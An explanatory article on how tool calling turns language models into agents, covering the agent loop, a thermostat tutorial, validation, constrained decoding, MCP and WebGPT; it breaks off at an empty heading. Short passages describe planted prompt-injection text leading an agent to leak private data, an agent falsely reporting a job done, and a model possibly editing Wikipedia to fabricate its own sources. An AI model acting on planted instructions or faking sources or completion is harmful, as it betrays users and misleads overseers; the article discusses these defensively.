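# How tool calling turns a language model into an agent

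## What a language model does alone, and what a tool adds

Tool calling lets a large language model use other software. The model itself only produces text. With tool calling, a program around the model checks that text for requests in an agreed format, carries them out (for example, by searching the web or editing a file) and returns the results to the model as more text. The model then produces its next output from an input that includes those results. This cycle is the core of the systems that companies now sell as AI agents, from coding assistants to programs that operate a web browser.

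### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such steps. Many chat programs display the reply as it grows, since each token is ready before the next one exists, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains in an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

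A language model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an output. Nothing else carries over from one request to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with a small chatbot. The user types that their shirt is blue, and the model compliments the color. When the user then asks what color the shirt is, the model replies that it has no way to know what the user is wearing. The chatbot had sent only the newest line each time, so the second request did not include the first. A few lines of code fix this by keeping a list of everything the user and the model have written and sending the whole list with every request. The model then answers correctly because the earlier messages are in its context, while its weights, the numbers set by training, are unchanged.

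Long conversations therefore take a lot of computation. If every exchange adds $L$ tokens, the $n$-th request carries $nL$ tokens, and the first $n$ requests together carry $L \cdot n(n+1)/2$, which grows with the square of $n$. Codex resends its history in this way so that each request is self-contained. Bolin's remedy is caching. When a new request begins with the exact text of the previous one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. Each model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens that the input and reply can contain together in one request.

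### What the model cannot supply

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. That knowledge stops where training stopped. Educated Guesswork shows the text that one program prepares for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Near the top, the text lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of 4 March 2026. The model has no clock, so software has to write the date into the context. Software also has to add any news from the 21 months between those dates.

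Live and private facts have the same problem in a worse form. A bank balance, the files on someone's laptop and the number of seats left on a flight were never in the training text, or were there only as they stood on some past day. The lack of a fact does not stop the output, though. The formula above gives probabilities for any context whatever, so a request for an account balance still produces tokens. They may form a sensible refusal or a plausible invented figure, depending on the model's training and instructions. (The default instructions for Mistral Small, also in the tutorial's printout, tell the model to admit when it lacks information.)

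Text also changes nothing by itself. A model can write an email and then report that it was sent when it wasn't. Hallinan and colleagues list this inability to act along with knowledge fixed at training, and add that models often fail at simple operations such as adding numbers. A chat-only assistant, meaning a model whose output goes only to a reader, has all of these limits. A user can work around them by hand, for example by looking up a balance and pasting it into the chat, or by copying a draft into a mail program and sending it. Tool calling automates this copying into and out of the chat.

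### Tools and the agent loop

A tool is a function, program or service that the model can ask other software to run. Hallinan and colleagues describe each one by four parts:

$$t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$$

Here $n_i$ is the tool's name, $d_i$ describes what it does, $p_i$ lists its parameters, and $e_i$ is the function that runs. Only $n_i$, $d_i$ and $p_i$ go into the context. The function $e_i$ stays in the harness, the ordinary software around the model, so the model works from the tool's documentation, not its code.

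Codex has a tool named "shell", with a short description and a required parameter for the command to run. Suppose the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names "shell" and gives the argument `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. (The markers that set a tool call off from ordinary prose differ from model to model.) On its own, the call has no more effect than the sentence about the email. The harness recognizes it, runs the command and writes the output into the context, where it is called an observation. The model can then base its answer on the file's contents instead of on parametric knowledge alone. Researchers call this grounding. The model has no independent check on the observation, so if a tool returns an old copy of the file, the model works from that copy.

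In the agent loop, the model decides what to do, the harness acts, and the model reads the observation and decides again. Each pass is a turn, although Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Engineers commonly call a model in this loop an agent if its outputs determine which actions the harness takes and when the work stops.

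Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a method for mixing written reasoning with actions, give a notation that fits any such loop. At step $t$ the context holds every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The first observation, $o_1$, is the user's request. The model picks its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a probability distribution over possible actions given the context. The harness carries out the action, and the context grows:

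$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

"Policy" may suggest some extra planning component, but a bare language model already has one. An action is a string of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_K$, and its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the string:

$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(y_k \mid c_t, y_{<k})$$

When a model outputs a web search call instead of a final answer, it is continuing a text, just as it does in a chat. In an agent, the harness treats some of these continuations as commands.

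As a program, the loop is short:

```
context = tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call: show output and stop
    observation = harness runs the tool call
    context = context + output + observation
```

The fourth line is the stopping rule. The loop ends at the first output without a tool call, so the model decides when to stop. That output might be a finished answer, a question for the user, or a false report that the job is done, since nothing in these six lines compares the final message with what the tools did. Developers often add a second rule that does not depend on the model, such as a maximum number of turns, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as common practice. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps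 or fewer before a person had to step in.

### Read tools and write tools

A read tool only fetches information, for instance by searching the web, opening a file or looking up an order. A write tool changes something outside the conversation, for instance by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. A wrong call to a read tool usually wastes some time and may lead to a wrong answer, but a wrong call to a write tool can delete a database, which a better answer on the next turn will not restore.

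Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, action tools, which modify something, and a small class of reasoning tools, such as calculators. About half of the published tools were perception tools and 36% were action tools. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, overtaking perception tools. These figures count downloads of the software packages that contain the tools, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the packages to download data. Downloads also don't show whether a model ever called a tool, so the trend is probably a better guide to what developers were trying out than to what agents did.

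To ask the user before a risky step, the harness needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. The protocol has labels for this, which a tool's developer can set. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), a tool without labels is assumed to write data, and possibly destroy it, until its developer marks it otherwise. A harness might then run a read-only tool straight away but show a dialog before deleting files. The labels are hints that nothing enforces, so a dishonest developer can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. The project therefore recommends treating labels from untrusted sources as information only and relying on other measures, such as network controls, for real guarantees.

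Some tools cannot be classified as only reading or only writing. The shell tool in Codex reads when the command is `cat README.md` and writes when the command deletes that file. Reading can also be unsafe, because a web page or calendar entry can contain instructions that an attacker planted, and models cannot reliably distinguish these from the user's own. If the model can only read public pages, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. If it can also access private data and send messages, the same planted text can get the data sent to the attacker. The project's post concludes that the risk depends on the whole set of tools in a session and cannot be judged from any one of them.

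### Competing definitions of an agent

Engineers agree far more about the loop than about the meaning of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term still has no standard definition and traces the disagreement to its first uses in computer science in the 1970s.

The broadest definition of an agent in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their software agents take in keystrokes and act by displaying things on a screen, so a chat-only assistant qualifies. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat does too. Russell and Norvig concede that even a pocket calculator fits, though viewing it as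 an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. They intend the definition as a way to analyze systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable for a textbook, but the definition can't be used to show what a tool adds, because a language model without tools already counts as an agent.

Simon Willison, a programmer who once collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, proposes a much narrower one in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He includes a goal because it implies a point at which the loop stops, and the goal may come from a person or another model. This definition excludes thermostats and chat-only assistants, but it includes a model that only runs searches, since it doesn't require tools that can make changes.

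In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents by who controls the sequence of steps. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence in advance. For example, one call to the model writes marketing copy and the next translates it. In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", which blurs the distinction. In practice, Anthropic's definition of an agent is close to Willison's, but the two can disagree about a system in which one model drafts, a second criticizes, and a program sends the draft back for revision. This system has a loop and a goal, and if the models also call tools, it arguably meets Willison's definition, but Anthropic classes it as a workflow. OpenAI's definition, which Lassiter and Bent compare with Anthropic's, is based on results. It defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for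 the user, so a good enough workflow could qualify.

Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four properties that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. The system reaches a goal without instructions on how to reach it, affects the world without a person in between, behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes. A system that takes only the topic and finds the papers itself is more agentic. On this account, many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they do one specified thing inside one building. Kapoor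 and colleagues also treat agency as a spectrum, and they count tool use and control by the model among the factors that make a system more agentic.

A list of agents needs a cutoff somewhere on this spectrum. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 30 deployed systems, uses much the same graded properties but sets thresholds for inclusion. Among other conditions, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. The index treats chat products with web search separately, as systems that mainly retrieve and summarize.

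Applied to five simple systems, the definitions with a cut-off give these results:

| System | Russell and Norvig | Willison | Anthropic | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chat-only assistant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Program that always searches once, then has a model summarize | Yes | No: the model requests nothing | No: a workflow | No |
| Model that chooses its own searches in a loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it cannot write |
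| Model that edits files and runs commands in a loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can handle general tasks |

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, so on their view the table would show how much agency each system has instead of a yes or no. The file-editing model would be at the high end and the thermostat near zero.

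## A thermostat agent, followed step by step

A language model with two tools can do the job of a wall thermostat, and unlike the thermostat, it meets Willison's and Anthropic's definitions of an agent. Educated Guesswork builds such an agent in fewer than 350 lines of JavaScript and shows the text that passes between the model, the harness and the tools. The model is Mistral Small, which has roughly 20 billion parameters and runs on a modest personal computer. Educated Guesswork acknowledges that a stronger model would probably do better, but the weaker model's mistakes make it easier to see which part of the system does what.

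### From the request to the reading

The harness holds a definition of each tool, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. This is the definition of the thermometer:

```json
{
  "name": "read_temperature",
  "description": "Return the room temperature in degrees Celsius",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "The room name"}
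    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The part under `parameters` is a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. This tool takes one required argument, `location`, which must be a string.

The user types, "Use the available tools to find out the current temperature." The harness sends this request and the definition to Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine. A model reads a single sequence of tokens, not JSON fields, so Ollama rewrites everything as one text in the layout that the model's developer used in training, called a chat template. Users and most programmers never see the result, and the tutorial needed a modified version of Ollama to print it.

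Every model family has its own template. For Mistral Small, Ollama pastes the JSON definitions almost unchanged between a marker that opens the list of tools and a marker that closes it. The user's request follows, between two more markers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Ollama turns the same definition into a line in the style of the programming language TypeScript, with the descriptions as comments:

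```
type read_temperature = (_: { location: string }) => any;
```

The gpt-oss text ends with a marker that opens an empty assistant message, so the natural continuation is a reply. OpenAI (2025) warns in *OpenAI Harmony Response Format*, its guide to this template, that the gpt-oss models do not work correctly without the template. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a wrongly formatted prompt will, at the least, make tool calling worse.

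Mistral Small continues its text with a marker that announces tool calls and then a short piece of JSON. Ollama recognizes the marker and passes the call to the harness in a standard form:

```json
{
  "id": "call_5wrxuo5r",
  "function": {
    "name": "read_temperature",
    "arguments": {"location": "living room"}
  }
}
```

The harness detects a call by checking whether the response has a non-empty list of tool calls. If the list is empty, the harness prints the text for the user. Here the list contains a call to `read_temperature`, so the harness looks up that function in its own table, runs it with the given arguments and gets back the string "25". It then adds the call and the observation to the context, both with the same identifier, because "25" would be ambiguous without the call. It sends the whole context to the model again, and the model replies that the current temperature is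 25°C.

### The invented room and the fake thermometer

The user never named a room, but the schema requires one, so the model filled in "living room". In other runs of the same request, the model asked which room the user meant. Both are plausible continuations of the same text, and which one appears depends partly on chance. The guess is visible only in the arguments of the call, because the final reply gives a temperature without mentioning any room.

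The number has a worse problem. The function behind `read_temperature` is a stub, a stand-in that programmers use before the real code exists. It ignores its argument and always returns 25, and there is no thermometer. The model cannot detect this. Its context contains a description that promises a room temperature and then a string that looks like one, and a working thermometer in a warm room would have produced the same text. Asking again wouldn't help either, as a steady 25 is what one expects from a room. The model did ground its answer in an observation, but the observation had no connection to the room. (Models also meet observations that are wrong in more suspicious ways, which leave them more to go on.)

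### Turning on the heat

To make a thermostat, the tutorial adds a tool called `turn_on_heat`, which also requires a `location`. The user now asks for the temperature in the living room and tells the model to use the right tool to turn on the heat if the reading is under 40 Celsius. The run takes three outputs from the model:

1. The model calls `read_temperature` for the living room, and the harness returns "25".
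2. The model calls `turn_on_heat` with no arguments at all, and the harness returns "The heat is now on".
3. The model produces text without a call. It reports that 25°C is below 40°C and that it has turned on the heat.

The model compares 25 with 40 while predicting text. Nobody programmed that comparison, whereas a wall thermostat has it built into its circuitry. The step is visible with gpt-oss because that model writes out its reasoning before it acts. It writes that 25 is less than 40 and that the heating tool is therefore needed, then calls `turn_on_heat`.

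Mistral Small's second call omits `location`, which the schema requires, while the gpt-oss call included the living room. The harness ran the Mistral Small call anyway, because the tutorial's code doesn't check arguments against the schema and the heating function ignores its arguments. In a real house, the same empty call might crash the program, do nothing or heat every room, depending on how the programmer wrote the function.

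The heater is also a stub. It returns a sentence but switches nothing on, so the final message, "I have turned on the heat for you", is false, although it is the right conclusion to draw from the context. The tool returns a sentence because an earlier version returned an empty string, and the model then told the user that it had no access to external tools.

### The same tools, described instead of used

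The next run used the same model, two tools and harness, but changed a few words of the request. The new version asked the model to use the tools to find the temperature and to "turn on the heat" if it was under 40, without mentioning a tool for the heating. The model again read the temperature as "25". It then wrote that it had no real-time data and could not control physical devices, and gave the user numbered instructions to find a thermometer, check the reading, and set the thermostat or switch on a space heater.

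This output contains no tool call, so the harness printed it and the loop ended. The text is fine as advice to a person in a cold room, and a chat-only assistant could have given it. But it contradicts the model's context, which included a successful call to a thermometer and the definition of a tool for turning on the heat. The denial was true in one respect, because there was no heater behind the tool. The model couldn't have known that, and the same text would have left the room cold even if the heater had been real.

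Having tools in the context therefore doesn't make a model use them. In the notation of the previous section, the policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ assigns probability both to a heating call and to a page of heating advice, and the wording of the request changes how likely each is. The size of that effect is hard to judge here because the tutorial prints one run of each version and warns that results vary from run to run. Training also matters a great deal, since developers train models to recognize when a call is appropriate, and a 20-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Together AI, a company that runs models for software developers, still lists a related failure, in which a model answers from training knowledge when it needed fresh data. It suggests a remedy similar to the tutorial's, an explicit instruction such as always looking up a price before quoting it.

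The harness can also prevent a call from becoming an action. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer's post on the forum of LangChain, a library for building agents, describes an agent that handled short tasks well. On questions that needed about five or more calls, the model eventually produced a call that the software did not recognize, so the software took the call's raw text as the final answer and stopped. This is one user's report and the cause was still unclear, but the effect follows from the loop's stopping rule.

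### Why generation has to stop at the call

A language model can keep generating text after it writes a tool call, because nothing built into it makes it wait for the result. In a transcript like this one, a temperature normally follows a temperature request. If the software kept generating, the model could write "21" where the tool's result belongs and then base its reply on that number. The transcript would look as if the tool had returned a reading, though no tool had run.

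The gpt-oss models have a special token for the end of a tool call, and OpenAI instructs developers to stop generating when it appears. A different token marks the end of a final answer, so the last token determines whether the harness runs a tool or finishes. After running the tool, the harness adds a message whose header names the tool as the author, then opens a blank message for the assistant. The model's earlier computation ended with the tool call, and a new one now begins on the longer text.

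With gpt-oss, the harness also has to send back the reasoning the model wrote before the call, because a call may come in the middle of a chain of reasoning and the model needs the earlier part to continue. Once the model has given a final answer, the harness can usually drop the old reasoning.

The labels on messages also indicate which should take priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's guide ranks system messages first, then the developer's, the user's and the assistant's, with tool results last. A web page that a tool returns should therefore carry less weight than the user's request. The model learns to apply this ranking in training, and no code enforces it.

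### Checking a call before running it

The tutorial's harness checks only whether a tool with the requested name exists. If it doesn't, the harness throws an error without returning an explanation to the model. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) describes a more careful design for a small coding agent called Coderlet. Its harness waits for the complete response, checks the identifier of every call, and compares every tool name and the form of the arguments with the definitions. If a call fails these checks, the harness doesn't run it and writes a rejection into the context as an observation, so the model can correct the call on the next turn.

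With this check, the empty `turn_on_heat` call would have produced an error about the missing location. The invented room would have passed, because the schema only requires a string and "living room" is one. A developer could restrict `location` to a list of rooms in the house, which would exclude "garage" in a house without one, but the living room would be on that list. This kind of validation checks the form of a call but not whether its values match what the user wanted.

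Whether an error message reaches the model makes a practical difference. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives the example of a flight-booking tool. A schema can require a date to have the right format but not to be in the future, so the tool's own code has to check that. Under the protocol's older, ambiguous rules, some software didn't pass the resulting error to the model. The proposal reports that Cursor, a coding assistant, typically chose dates in 2024 when a user gave only a day and month, then repeated the same failing call three times because the model wasn't told what was wrong. The protocol's maintainers accepted the change, and such errors now go to the model as ordinary tool results.

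A good error message also contains what the model needs for its next attempt. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the model requests a note named "drafts", which does not exist. It receives an observation that the note is missing and that the only known note is "welcome", which it can then request. In another example, a weather tool accepts two-letter US state codes. The input "California" is rejected before the tool's code runs, and the model receives the length limit.

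A call can pass validation and still be one the harness should not run, such as a correctly formatted transfer to the wrong bank account. Together AI's rule is that a tool request is not authorization, and it recommends human confirmation before any irreversible action, such as sending money or deleting data.

### Constrained decoding

Instead of rejecting malformed calls afterwards, software can prevent the model from producing them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method, constrained decoding. The software first converts the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. After every token, it works out the set $V_t$ of tokens that could come next in a valid text, and gives all others a probability of zero. With the next-token probabilities from the previous section, the new ones are

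$$P'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_t} P(v \mid x_{<t})} & \text{if } x_t \in V_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The set changes at every step. An opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through the name of an argument. For the heating tool, $V_t$ would exclude the closing brace until the model had written a location, so the model could not produce the empty call.

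OpenAI compared constrained decoding with training alone on its own test of complicated schemas. A version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. GPT-4 from June 2023 had scored below 40%. Even a 7% failure rate matters for an agent because it makes many calls. If each of 20 calls independently had a 93% chance of matching its schema, all 20 would match in only about 23% of runs.

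The guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses a request or if a reply hits its length limit in the middle of an object. Even when it holds, the values can be wrong. Constrained decoding may even encourage guesses like "living room", because once the model has begun a call, it has to put some string in the required field even if the user didn't supply one. The model can avoid guessing only by asking a question instead of making a call.

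The feature also has drawbacks, and at launch developers had to switch it on for each tool. Preparing a new schema typically took up to ten seconds, or up to a minute for a complex one, though only on the first request. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, whom Willison quotes, gave another reason for leaving it off by default: failures become rarer but more catastrophic, because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. Whoever runs an open model has to supply the constraint themselves. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss warns that a schema in the prompt influences the output but doesn't guarantee that the output will match it. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can enforce grammars with a component called XGrammar, which keeps track of nested structures such as lists inside lists.

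### Several calls at once, or one per turn

Many models can write several calls in one response. An agent fixing a bug, for instance, might ask for the source file and the test file together, which saves a turn. The results may arrive in a different order from the calls, so the identifiers are needed to match each result to its call. If two calls read the temperatures of different rooms and the results are "19" and "25", only the identifiers show which room is which.

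Coderlet runs such calls one after another and returns the observations in the order the model wrote the calls. In Li's example, a response contains two calls, and the first names an unknown tool. The harness rejects that call, still runs the other, and returns both observations on the next turn. The tutorial's harness takes only the first call in the list and silently drops the rest. If a model asked for the temperature in two rooms at once, it would get one answer, and its context would contain no record of the other request.

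Parallel calls are a mistake when one depends on the result of another. If the thermostat model had written `read_temperature` and `turn_on_heat` in the same response, it would have decided to turn on the heat before seeing the temperature, because no tool result enters the context until the response is complete. Together AI's list of common tool-use failures includes parallel calls where the developer intended a sequence. When OpenAI launched constrained decoding in 2024, it did not cover parallel calls, which was another reason to avoid them with OpenAI's models.

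Some developers therefore allow only one call per turn. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a robot harness that has this limit and otherwise uses nearly the same loop as a coding agent. The model calls tools for navigating a room or grasping an object, and a response without a call ends the task. The results of physical actions are hard to predict, so the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. This slows the robot on steps that could have run at the same time, but it prevents the model from making a call that assumes the gripper still holds a cup it has just dropped.

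A robot also lacks the error messages that software provides. A failed command on a computer usually returns an error code, but nothing comparable happens when a gripper closes on air. Thea therefore runs an evaluator after every attempt to handle an object. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this can help. Let a step succeed with probability $p$ on each attempt, let the harness allow up to $k$ attempts, and let the evaluator judge each attempt correctly with probability $\alpha$. The harness tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which has the probability

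$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

The probability that the step ends in a success that the evaluator recognizes is then the sum over all attempts:

$$p^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} r^{\,j-1}\, p\,\alpha = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

Without retries, a ten-step task with $p = 0.85$ succeeds in $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, of runs. With up to five attempts per step, it succeeds in about 82% of runs if the evaluator is right 90% of the time, but only about 14% if the evaluator is right half the time, which is worse than never retrying. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates success for a robot that repeats the same bad grasp and underestimates it for one that learns from the failure.

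The thermostat agent has no evaluator, and its heater returns the same sentence whatever happens. With a real thermometer, the obvious improvement would be to read the temperature again later and check that it had risen.

### Turn limits and uncertain results

The tutorial's loop has no limit on the number of turns. If the user had asked the agent to keep heating until the room reached 26°C, the stub would have returned 25 every time, and a model that followed the instruction would never have stopped. Together AI describes a more common version of this problem, in which vague tool results lead a model to repeat nearly the same call. It recommends clearer results, such as a statement that a search found nothing, and a limit of 20 to 50 turns for most tasks, with more for coding agents.

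With these additions, the part of the loop after each model output looks like this:

```
if the output contains no tool call: show it and stop
for each tool call, in order:
    if the name or arguments are invalid: observation = error message
    else: observation = result of running the tool
    add the observation to the context with the call's identifier
if the number of turns has reached the limit: stop
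```

Neither stopping at the limit nor crashing undoes what an agent has already done. If it has sent three of five emails when the harness cuts it off, those three remain sent. Li points out that a tool may change a file just before the harness fails to save its record of the session, and recommends that the harness report an uncertain result as uncertain. Someone should then check whether the original call went through before running it again. This check matters little for a thermometer reading, but it can prevent a duplicate payment.

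*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on professional work, finds that current harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex share a main loop of this kind. Around this loop, they add components that assemble the instructions, hand parts of a task to other agents, and condense the context when it grows too long.

### From function calling to a common protocol

Before companies offered tool calling as a feature, developers could ask a model for commands in an agreed format, but they had to parse the text themselves and retry when the format was wrong. OpenAI introduced a standard interface on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*. Developers could now describe functions to new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with JSON schemas and get back a JSON object with the arguments for a call. OpenAI had trained both models to detect when a request needs a function.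 For example, a model could turn a question about a company's top ten customers into a call to a function that ranks customers by revenue. Willison observed the same day that this was in effect an implementation of ReAct, which Yao and colleagues had published the year before. The announcement also warned about malicious instructions in tool results and advised developers to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying anything.

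A company that wanted its thermostat to work with several assistants had to write a separate connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol standardizes this connection. The company runs a server that lists its tools and carries out calls to them, and any harness that supports the protocol can connect to it.

The model needs no new ability for this. A server describes each tool by a name, a description and a schema, just as the tutorial's harness does. The harness collects the descriptions from all servers, adds any tools of its own, and puts everything into the context through the usual chat template. When the model produces a call, the harness looks up which server provides the tool and forwards the call there. The model calls a remote thermostat the same way it calls a function in the harness. Educated Guesswork concludes that a protocol with a completely different syntax would require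 changes to the harness but not to the model.

The current version of the protocol, released on 28 July 2026, supports this point. Its largest change removes sessions, so servers no longer have to store earlier requests from the same client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything needed to process it, much as a request to a language model carries the whole conversation, and any copy of the server can answer it. This change required rewriting clients, servers and the software kits for building them. If a server needs to connect several calls, a tool can return an identifier, which the model passes back in the next call as an ordinary string argument defined in the tool's schema.

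Two smaller changes relate to problems from the thermostat example. A server can now answer a call with a request for more input, such as a missing argument or a confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A heating server could use this to ask which room the user means, if the model left the location out instead of inventing one. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to confirm queries that would delete data. Servers also now list their tools in a fixed order. Tool definitions sit near the start of the context, so changing their order would prevent cache reuse and make every later token more expensive.

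Adoption is wide. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, gives more direct evidence of use in the project's announcement, where it reports that agents make nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month. GitHub (2026) moved its server to the new version before the official release and noted that the main kits remain compatible with older versions.

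Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single company controls it. In November 2026 the project moved to two releases a year, in March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier target of December 2026.

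## Answering from web pages, from WebGPT to current search agents

A web search returns a page of links to text that other people wrote, not one short string like the thermometer in the last example. The model has to decide which links to open, what to keep and when it has read enough. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to answer questions by operating a text-only web browser. This was about two years before OpenAI offered function calling to developers.

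### The browser and its commands

WebGPT could write these commands:

| Command | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the current page |
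| Scroll up or down, top, back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| End, to answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End, as nonsense or controversial | Stops without an answer |

The model writes one command per turn. The harness ignores any other text but still counts it toward the maximum number of actions, which was 100 in the main tests.

All of these are read tools. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce the trick if the model ever stumbled on it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only run searches and follow existing links. OpenAI put a similar limit on its later search agent, deep research, to prevent data leaks. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025),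 the agent cannot make up web addresses, so planted instructions can't get it to send out a user's secret key inside one.

Codex resends the whole conversation on every turn, but WebGPT started each step with a fresh context containing a written summary of the current state. In the earlier notation, it chose its action from $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ instead of $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $s_t$ is the summary. The summary contained the question, a record of past actions, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, which left little room for a history of full web pages. The drawback was that the model lost anything the summary left out, such as a useful sentence it had read but not quoted before moving on.

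WebGPT therefore had to use the quote command to keep evidence for later. When the model wrote a quotation, the harness searched the current page for that text, ignoring capitalization and spacing. It saved the passage, along with the page's title and domain, only if it found a match, so WebGPT could not save an invented quotation.

Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its references. If it had at least one reference, the harness gave it a new context with only the question and the numbered quotes. The model wrote its answer from those and could no longer open pages. In one sample answer, on why some words count as "bad", the model cites two of its five quotes, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

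### Training and results

GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so Nakano and colleagues first collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people who answered questions with the same browser. Each demonstration took around 15 minutes. Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model learned to imitate the demonstrators' commands and answers.

Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied. The team therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a rater chose the better of two answers to the same question, and used them to train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, each after its own round of browsing, and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these selected answers to single answers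 from the same model 68% of the time. Part of the benefit may come from the extra browsing, since 64 attempts visit many more pages than one and so have more chances to find good sources.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They also preferred its answers, with references removed, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The harness blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators because both sides gave references that raters could check and were trying to write the same kind of answer, whereas many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies.

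The team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. The second number matters because refusing to answer counts as true. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer.

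Search can make a model's answers better or worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with a plain prompt answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But search made the answer worse when the question was whether a wish made in a dream will come true. GPT-3 declined to comment, while WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages on questions like these, which differ from the ELI5 questions it was trained on.

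### What the references were for

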